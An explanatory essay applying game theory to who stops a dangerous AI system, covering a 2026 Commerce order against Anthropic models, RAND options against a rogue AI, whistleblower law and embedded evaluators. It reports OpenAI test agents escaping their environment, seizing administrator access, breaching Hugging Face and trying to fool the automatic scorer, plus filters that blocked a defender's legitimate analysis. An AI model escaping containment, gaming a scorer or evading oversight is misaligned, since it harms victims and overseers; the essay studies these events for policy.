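On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could have kept serving its American customers.

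The department cited national security, but the government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

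In the standard game, whoever acts bears the cost c. Here the department acted, but Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost. If a model earns 1 billion dollars a year, an 18-day suspension costs about 49 million in sales even if every customer comes back. The department had to prepare the order and risk a legal and political fight.

An agency that can order a suspension at little cost to itself has no need to wait for somebody else to act, so such orders are one way around free riding. But a volunteer's own costs normally discourage it from acting on weak evidence. Suppose a suspension costs the agency $1 million and costs everyone together $50 million. If the agency ignores other people's costs, it will order the suspension to prevent $2 million of harm.

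The two sides in the June case disagreed about whether the models were dangerous. Neither was hoping the other would go first, so it was not a volunteer's dilemma. Anthropic suggested that the order came from a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law. The withdrawal was quick and complete because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed. An order would achieve much less against a system that had already left its developer's control.

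### Shutting down networks and power

The options are far more destructive for a system that has already spread around the world. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and the use of specialised AI against the rogue system. He chose measures that one actor could, in principle, carry out quickly and alone. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports his finding that none of the three is reliable and all risk catastrophic side effects.

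The internet has no single off switch. An attacker or a government could interfere with the protocols that its separate networks use to exchange traffic, but there are so many cables and spare routes that a full disconnection may be practically impossible, as the news site 112.ua reports from Vermeer's work. A government acting alone could cut off its own country, but this would harm its banks, shops and hospitals while the system kept running abroad. Gruetzemacher thinks partial disruption could still help, although the system would probably keep spreading elsewhere. A government that acts alone therefore faces an enormous c and removes only part of L.

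A nuclear explosion high above the ground can produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a very wide area. The United States produced a powerful one in 1962 when it detonated a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. Only a state with nuclear weapons and a way to lift them that high could do this. The pulse would also destroy equipment that people need in order to recover, and other nuclear powers might retaliate. Using one against an AI system could therefore start a nuclear war, which few dangers short of human extinction would justify.

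Specialised AI would do less physical damage if it worked. Vermeer considers two hypothetical kinds. One is a "hunter/killer" system that would find and delete the rogue one. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the system it was hunting, so whoever released it might create a second danger. The other is "digital vermin", programs that would multiply quickly and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs, though Vermeer is unsure that they could compete.

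Gruetzemacher places a widespread power shutdown in Class 2. Such a shutdown would interrupt medical care, food and water, and a global one would probably harm billions of people. He would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control of its future, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that such evidence may not arrive quickly.

Suppose a dangerous AI system could cause a loss of L, and trying to stop it would cause a loss of a × L. If p is the chance that the danger is real and s is the chance that the attempt works, acting prevents an average loss of p × s × L. A government that expects nobody else to act therefore gains by acting only if p is greater than a/s. For example, if a power shutdown would cause a tenth of the loss that the AI system could cause and has a 30% chance of working, the government should act only if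 it is more than about 33% sure that the danger is real.

The shutdown may also have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment from threat neutralization, which means removing the system so that it can't return. A contained system might leave dormant copies on people's phones and computers and restart when it detected authorities relaxing their controls. He therefore wants each measure to stay in place until investigators confirm that the threat is gone. If a network shutdown costs a country 1 billion dollars a day and the search takes a month, then c is 30 billion dollars. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be the surest remedy, but he doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

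A government can reduce these costs, and so lower its c, by preparing before anyone knows which government will have to act. Gruetzemacher recommends more resilient food and medicine supplies and spare capacity in the power system, partly because leaders who know their country could survive a shutdown are more likely to order one.

### How spread changes the game

In the opening example, each of the five organisations could stop the system, but only if it knew about the danger. While a system runs only on its developer's machines, usually only the developer knows, so it is the only possible volunteer and can't wait for another organisation to act.

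Once the system has copied itself elsewhere, more organisations can notice it and act, but each can remove only the copies within its reach. Suppose the system runs on the machines of five cloud providers and survives if even one leaves it running. A provider that disconnects its machines incurs c for certain but benefits only if the other four do the same, so acting is worthwhile if the chance that all four act is greater than a.

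Once the system has spread, a provider has reason to act only if it trusts the others to act too. With a = 0.2 and five providers deciding independently, each of the others must be at least 67% likely to act. This threshold rises to 84% with ten providers and 92% with twenty. It equals a^(1/(n−1)), which is each player's chance of waiting in the standard game. Doubt about one provider can be enough to stop the other nineteen. As in the stag hunt, everyone acting and nobody acting are both equilibria.

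A system also becomes much harder to shut down or contain once it spreads. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to involve only two or three data centres, since a system able to leave one would probably reach many. He describes a short period after an escape in which the system still depends on machines that people can identify. This is the best time to act, but the evidence is also weakest then.

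A developer whose system sets off an alarm during a test has to choose between stopping at once and waiting for better evidence. Suppose that stopping the test today costs $1 million. If the developer waits until tomorrow, it will learn either that the alarm was false or that the system has spread and will cost $1 billion to contain. For the world as a whole, waiting is better only if the chance of spread is below 0.1%. But if the developer expects to pay only $50 million of the $1 billion, it will wait whenever it thinks the chance is below 2%. So even a developer that calculates perfectly will wait when the chance is between 0.1% and 2%, although stopping would be better for the world as a whole.

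RAND's earlier study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, suggests that real organisations are badly placed to make this choice. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for deciding when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

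### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, to test whether they could find and exploit security flaws. The environment was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

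Weeks earlier, in May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for each other on a shared server that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time, but OpenAI let the work continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to the security test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity made the server unavailable, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline on 5 July, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. Taking the server offline counted as a first action,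 but it failed in the way Gruetzemacher describes, because OpenAI relaxed the containment before it had removed the cause.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI says that the agents wanted solutions to the test. But METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated at OpenAI's request and found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automatic scorer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

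Hugging Face noticed the agents first. They had been in its systems for about three days, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*. On 16 July, the company disclosed in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and that it had removed the intruder and informed the police. It did not yet know whose model was responsible.

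OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time because agents were attacking the company's internal systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

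| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of trouble | About three days after the agents got in | Late May, over six weeks before the breach |
| Decisive action | Removed the agents from its systems by 16 July | Began stopping the tests on 19 July |
| Public statement | 16 July | 21 July |
| Main costs | Rebuilding about a third of its infrastructure, replacing credentials, investigating | Rebuilding research systems, abandoning a research model, slower research |

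On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but it also credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the agents on Hugging Face's systems. According to the later technical report, OpenAI's alarm of 19 July came six days after the main breach had ended and concerned a different target.

Safety filters meant to prevent misuse also made it harder for Hugging Face to respond to the attack. It first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

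Neither company's statement gives a total for its losses. The closest figure is in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. The sum is a poor measure of the damage because it is a public demand by the injured party. OpenAI's costs may still grow, since two members of Congress cited the breach on 23 July when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on shutdown powers.

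### Whether the breach was a volunteer's dilemma

For most of the incident, OpenAI's staff had nobody outside the company to wait for, because until 11 July no other company knew what the agents were doing or could switch them off. The staff let the test continue in June because they did not think it was dangerous enough to stop, so they were more like the witness in the Genovese case who went back to bed than like a player in a volunteer's dilemma who hopes that somebody else will act.

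The cost of acting may have influenced that judgement. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. For them, the cost of acting was a late release, while much of the damage from a breach would fall on other companies. This resembles the case in which the only actor able to prevent a harm would suffer too little of it to act.

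Teams inside OpenAI may have faced something closer to a volunteer's dilemma. One team saw the agents' unauthorised internet access in May, on-call staff saw suspicious activity in June, and other responders found the compromised server in July. Any of them could have pressed for a halt. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' message board, and it has promised to settle who has the authority to pause a test. When responsibility is unclear, each team can more easily leave the decision to another. But OpenAI's account does not show that anyone did this, and misjudgement explains the events equally well.

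Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, two companies could act, but neither could free ride on the other. Hugging Face would have removed the intruders whatever anyone else did, because its own data was at risk. It could not switch off the models and did not know who was running them. OpenAI could switch them off but did not know that they had attacked anyone. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, who had to recommend a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, also said that finding out who was responsible was a key need.

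Hugging Face's response ended the attack only on its own systems, and agents continued to attack OpenAI's. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on 19 July another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to stop the tests and clean up its network.

Hugging Face's public statement fits the volunteer's dilemma best. The company spoke before anyone else, and it had to admit a serious security failure to warn every other company that hosts AI systems. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, whose owners could have raised the alarm if they had noticed. But the statement may not have changed how the incident ended. OpenAI stopped the tests because of its own alarm, and the stolen credentials would probably have led it to Hugging Face anyway.

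OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. The company says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, and in June the on-call staff received an alarm, investigated it and let the test continue.

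## Exposing a dangerous system

Exposing a dangerous system, unlike shutting it down, works only if someone who controls the machines responds. Two OpenAI employees reportedly gave warnings before the July 2026 breach, but these did not stop the tests.

Exposure also differs in who bears the harm. An employee can send a file to a regulator in a few minutes without interrupting anyone's service, so society loses very little, but the employee may lose their job. Duplicate exposure has some value, because a second employee who confirms a colleague's warning makes it easier to believe, whereas a cloud provider adds nothing by suspending a system that the developer has already taken offline.

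### How many witnesses it takes

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerous and will order it offline if that estimate reaches 50%. An employee is ten times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't. One warning raises the regulator's estimate to about 34%, and a second, independent warning raises it to 84%, so exposure takes two volunteers. But if the first employee instead hands over internal logs that are 50 times as likely to exist if the danger is real, the estimate rises to 72% and one volunteer is enough.

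(The second warning is worth less if both employees read the same log, and nothing at all if one of them is only repeating the other.)

If it takes two employees to expose a dangerous system, one who comes forward alone loses their job without exposing it. As in other games that need several volunteers, everyone may therefore keep quiet unless each believes the others are fairly willing to speak.

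A public warning helps with this. Once one employee has spoken, the other four face the ordinary one-volunteer game over who will confirm the warning, and with a = 0.2 at least one of them does so 88% of the time. The first witness therefore has the hardest decision. Good documents matter so much because they let that person succeed without relying on anyone else.

### What an employee stands to lose

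An employee who exposes an AI company risks losing their job and their shares in the company, being sued for breach of confidentiality, and struggling to find other work in a small industry. The shares can be the largest loss. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he stood to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

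After the report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and pledged not to cancel their shares. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop such terms and to let staff raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

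This case fits the volunteer's dilemma well. Everyone who had signed gained from the change, while the few people who disclosed the terms took the risk. It was also an easy case, because OpenAI could drop the clause without giving up any product or delaying any research. The company would have to give up much more to act on a warning that a profitable model is dangerous.

Exposing a dangerous system also offers the employee much less in return. Suppose a warning would cost an employee $1 million in pay and shares, and has a 50% chance of preventing $1 billion of harm. If that harm would fall evenly on 300 million people, the employee's own expected benefit is less than $2. The ratio a is then very large, and a selfish employee would stay silent even if no one else knew of the danger. But an employee who cares about other people's losses more than 1/500 as much as their own should speak. Exposure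 is therefore a volunteer's dilemma only among employees who care that much about others, each of whom would still prefer that a colleague take the risk.

### Two cases from the autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Other lawmakers called for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), and the speaker of New York's city council invited Coxon to testify and urged other AI whistleblowers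 to do the same.

Coxon's case shows how widely one person's warning can spread. But he described the companies' general behavior, which required no secret documents, and did not identify a specific system that someone could shut down. His warning led to hearings and proposals within a month. That is quick for a political response, but an emergency would require a faster one.

The personal risk was more obvious three weeks later, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that they had broken its rules on confidential information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026), and later denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute the company's account. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR,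 the nonprofit that investigated the July breach, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter in which the three warn that their dismissal has made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

It is still unclear what they shared, so it's hard to say whether OpenAI punished whistleblowers or enforced an ordinary rule. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, c for the remaining employees depends on what they expect to happen to them if they speak up. Suppose five employees know about a danger, and the dismissals make each of them think that speaking up is three times as risky, so that a rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance that none of them speaks up then rises from 5.6% to 22%.

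### Whether colleagues leave it to each other

In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) tested whether insiders report less when other insiders could do it instead. They adapted the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and everyone gets nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Their version had several responders. The insiders among them knew how much money the proposer had, and the outsiders found out only if an insider blew the whistle.

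Suppose a proposer offers 2 units to each of four responders. If the pot holds 10 units, everyone, including the proposer, gets 2, but an outsider may suspect a larger pot and reject the offer. An insider who reveals the pot's size prevents that and protects his or her own 2 units. If the pot holds 40 units, the proposer is keeping 32, and an insider gains no money by telling the outsiders, so only concern for them or for fairness could explain doing it.

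In an earlier version of the study, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) reported that insiders who stood to gain from whistleblowing did not leave it to others, even though they would have gained more by free riding. When whistleblowing could only be altruistic, the presence of other insiders severely reduced it. The researchers concluded that policymakers should make sure potential whistleblowers see a benefit for their own group, but need not worry about free riding among them.

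That is bad for AI safety, because an employee who warns the public about a dangerous model is nearly always in the second situation. The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's contracts was closer to the first, since former staff wanted their own shares and freedom to speak. We can't tell from a laboratory game how large the effect would be in a company, where the reporter might lose a career and colleagues might disagree about whether there was anything to report.

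Even if sharing a secret makes each person much less likely to report it, the secret may still come out if enough people know it. Suppose an employee who alone knows of a danger would report it 20% of the time, but one who shares the knowledge would report it only 2% of the time. If one employee knows, the public finds out 20% of the time. If five know, it finds out less than 10% of the time, and if 200 know, 98% of the time. On these figures, the secrets most likely to be kept are those that a handful of people share, such as the test results of an unreleased model.

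### What the law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific US law on reporting dangerous AI systems. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to silence them. *California § 1107.1* (2025), as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The danger must be specific and substantial, and arise from a catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself.

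Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the reporter every month and give its directors and officers a summary every quarter. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a report, although the directors can still decide to do nothing. Under *SB 53*, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, and a court order in the employee's favour stays in force during an appeal.

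SB 53's main protections cover only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Other employees must rely on an older statute. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes that statute as covering all industries but protecting only reports of a violation of the law. An engineer outside the safety team who reports something dangerous but legal therefore has little protection.

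*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects people who disclose concerns to the press or to a private safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed would probably not have qualified for protection. Yet an outside expert may be the person who can tell whether a warning is sound. Without protection for going to one, a worried employee has to choose between a colleague who may do nothing and an official who may not understand.

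The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would reach further. Senator Coons's office, in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), says it would cover current and former employees who report violations of law, or a failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no threshold of 50 victims. An employee could complain to the Labor Department and then sue. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that no contract could waive these rights. But double back pay for one year at a $300,000 salary would be $600,000, which would not replace $2 million of shares unless a court awarded those too.

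The bill was introduced in May 2025. Twenty-two groups have urged the Senate committee in charge to support it, citing the severance and nondisclosure terms that AI companies allegedly use. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, did not list the bill among enacted laws.

The EU AI Office runs a secure channel for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, and it accepts anonymous reports. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback on what it has done can take three months, or six in exceptional cases, which is too slow for a system that is already spreading. Reports have been protected against retaliation only since 2 August 2026, and AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, points out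 that this protection depends on having a contract under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel but would have to rely on staying anonymous. Members of the public with no professional connection must use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name.

| | Part of the cost it reduces | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Dismissal, gag contracts, legal fees | Contractors, most staff outside safety roles, and people who tell the press or private groups |
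| Federal bill | Dismissal, lost pay, contracts that waive rights | Everyone, until Congress passes it |
| EU channel | Discovery of the reporter's identity, and retaliation under EU contracts | Staff with contracts outside the EU, who can report but have no protection from retaliation |

None of these measures makes another AI company hire a known whistleblower. Anonymity does reduce that risk, and it does so more in larger groups, because an employer is less likely to identify who revealed a secret if ten people knew it than if two did. If the cost of certain discovery is half of L, and the chance of discovery is one divided by the number who knew, then nobody reports 6.3% of the time with two people and 3.6% with ten. If the employer always identified the whistleblower, the figure for ten people would be 46%. This simple extension of the standard formula ignores how guilty or frightened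 people feel, but it suggests that anonymous channels help most in large groups, where diffusion of responsibility would otherwise do the most harm.

Anonymous reports are less credible than named ones because a regulator can't question a witness it can't identify, and three anonymous messages may come from one person. Anonymous reporters therefore need documents even more than named reporters do.

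### Evaluators whose job is to report

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company to check its safety claims. Reporting problems is the evaluator's job, which removes much of the free riding. Evaluators gain reputation when they find and publish a danger and lose it when they miss one.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions, and it wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six METR employees with access may publish without Anthropic's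 permission, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide the access and computing. This protects it from the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on the companies for access, so an evaluator that publishes something very damaging may risk its next assessment. Anthropic's other large partner, Accenture, is a commercial consulting firm. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way of funding them.

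OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the resulting programme is much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of the promise.

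| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, employee-like | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and must confirm anything based only on talks with employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models may appear |

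The limit on internal-only models is the most serious, because it would have covered the research model involved in the July breach. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, an evaluator who found a similar problem in such a model could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of its foundation's board, but not the public or another company in Hugging Face's position. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report, and ending the danger would then depend on the committee.

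Apollo's rule on conversations also means that an employee who tells an evaluator about a problem can't count on it becoming public unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, which let the company ask for a delay. A delay of a few weeks makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but not for a model that is about to escape.

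The evaluators' one good answer to these limits is to publish them. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that right as essential. METR did something similar in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Readers who know that a company has withheld something important can at least become suspicious.

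Publication may still change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Employees might also be less watchful because METR is on site. OpenAI's assessors each cover their own subject, so an employee would still have to notice a danger outside those four subjects and speak up.

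### Companies that report on themselves

A company whose AI system has attacked someone can warn others by admitting it. Other developers can then look for the same weakness and victims can change their passwords, but the company that admits the attack faces angry customers, lawsuits and investigations. If several companies know about the same weakness, each has a reason to let another announce it. If only one knows, it can't wait for another to speak, so it weighs the consequences of speaking against those of being caught.

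If an announcement would cost the company $20 million and the discovery of a cover-up would cost it $60 million, the company expects to lose less by keeping quiet when it thinks the chance of discovery is below one in three. This is true however useful the warning would be to everyone else.

OpenAI's record suggests this temptation is real. Its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. Nolan reports that OpenAI has since conceded it needs clearer disclosure standards. The week it dismissed the three researchers, OpenAI also announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". Many of them could not have protected themselves earlier, because only OpenAI knew which agents had gone where.

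In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments. The second company to admit this may suffer less, because the public has already heard something similar. But each company was describing its own incident, so neither could have relied on the other to disclose it.

OpenAI's candour has brought it legal trouble. California's attorney general has sued the company over the July breach, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's own account of when it learned of the attack as evidence of poor monitoring. The suit may be justified, and it may make developers more careful in their tests. It also shows lawyers at other companies that a detailed public statement can be used against the company that makes it.

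SB 53 makes some reporting compulsory. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a serious incident, such as a loss of control, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* adds that the office will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. Reporting to one office costs a company less than a public announcement, but other developers may not hear about the weakness for many months, and even then they won't be told which company had it. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. A company that expected a report to cost it $20 million would save money by paying the fine.

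## When a lone actor does harm

In the volunteer's dilemma, one player's act benefits everyone, but cutting off an AI system does so only if the danger is real. An organisation that cuts off a harmless system deprives its users of a service without preventing any harm, and it can do this without anyone's agreement. Each additional organisation able to stop a dangerous system can also stop a harmless one by mistake.

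### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to the tendency for a mistaken act to become more likely as more actors can each take it alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin expected the rabbits to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

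Suppose ten organisations can each shut down an AI system that is in fact harmless, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, all ten judge correctly with probability 0.95^10, or 60%. The other 40% of the time, somebody shuts the system down for no reason. With e as each actor's chance of making this mistake:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − e)^n

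For the five organisations in the opening example, this gives 23%.

In the paper's own model, e depends on how harmful the act would be. Each actor's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error, and each acts if its estimate is above zero. If the act would do one unit of harm and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit, a single actor acts 16% of the time. With four actors, there is about an even chance that at least one acts, even if none of them is selfish or biased. As the group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less accurate.

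The 40% figure is too high if the organisations share their sources. If all ten rely on the same faulty monitoring tool, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a false alarm will be closer to 5%.

The curse can also prevent action. When an action requires everyone's cooperation, one actor who wrongly disapproves can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. For example, an AI system might have spread to five cloud providers, all of which must disconnect it. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the system harmless, there is a 23% chance that at least one will leave it running.

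### Weighing false alarms against inaction

Free riding reduces false alarms, because an organisation that leaves action to others does so whether or not the danger is real. An organisation's readiness is the chance that it acts when it judges a system dangerous. The table covers ten organisations that always recognise a real danger and each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless system for a dangerous one. The first row uses the readiness that the standard formula gives for a = 0.2.

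| Readiness | Nobody acts, though the danger is real | Somebody acts, though the system is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 16.4% | 16.7% | 7.9% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 22.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 40.1% |

Which of these errors matters more depends on how likely the danger is and what each error costs. Let p be the chance that the system is dangerous, H the harm that a shutdown would then prevent, and K the cost of a needless shutdown, counting everyone's losses. Greater readiness is worthwhile if:

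p × H × (fall in failures to act) > (1 − p) × K × (rise in false alarms)

Moving from the first row to the second prevents 13.9 percentage points of failures and adds 6.1 points of false alarms. That pays if p × H is more than 0.44 times (1 − p) × K. Moving from 30% to 50% pays only if it is more than 3.1 times as large, and moving from 50% to 100% only if it is more than 180 times as large. The first increase in readiness mostly fills a gap where nobody would have acted. Later increases mostly produce duplicate volunteers, but each of them still adds chances to be wrong. (This calculation is original, and it ignores the cost of duplicate shutdowns.)

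If a needless shutdown costs $50 million, a real danger would cost $1 billion and the chance of danger is 10%, the ratio is 2.2, and a readiness of 30% is the best in the table. If the danger would cost $100 billion instead, the ratio is 222, and every organisation should act on its own judgement. But if the danger would cost $1 billion and is only 1% likely, the ratio is 0.2, and the low readiness that free riding produces is better than 30%. At 30%, about 93% of shutdowns would be mistakes, and people might stop taking alarms seriously.

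The answer also depends on the action. K is small when an organisation can restore the system within an hour, so the organisation should act on weak evidence, but K is very large for cutting off a region's power.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this, beginning with sharing and discussing evidence.

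If that fails or is impossible, each actor can correct its own estimate by asking what it should believe if it were the only one in favour. In an example where the true value and the errors vary by the same amount, a single actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1, which is the size of a typical error.

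The actors can also keep their opinions but hand over the decision. They might obey existing laws, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if they can't communicate, act only if they think a majority would agree. The paper doesn't recommend letting the tallest person decide, but even that would lift the curse, because only one judgement would count. American microbiologists handed over a decision in a similar way in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could discuss its safety.

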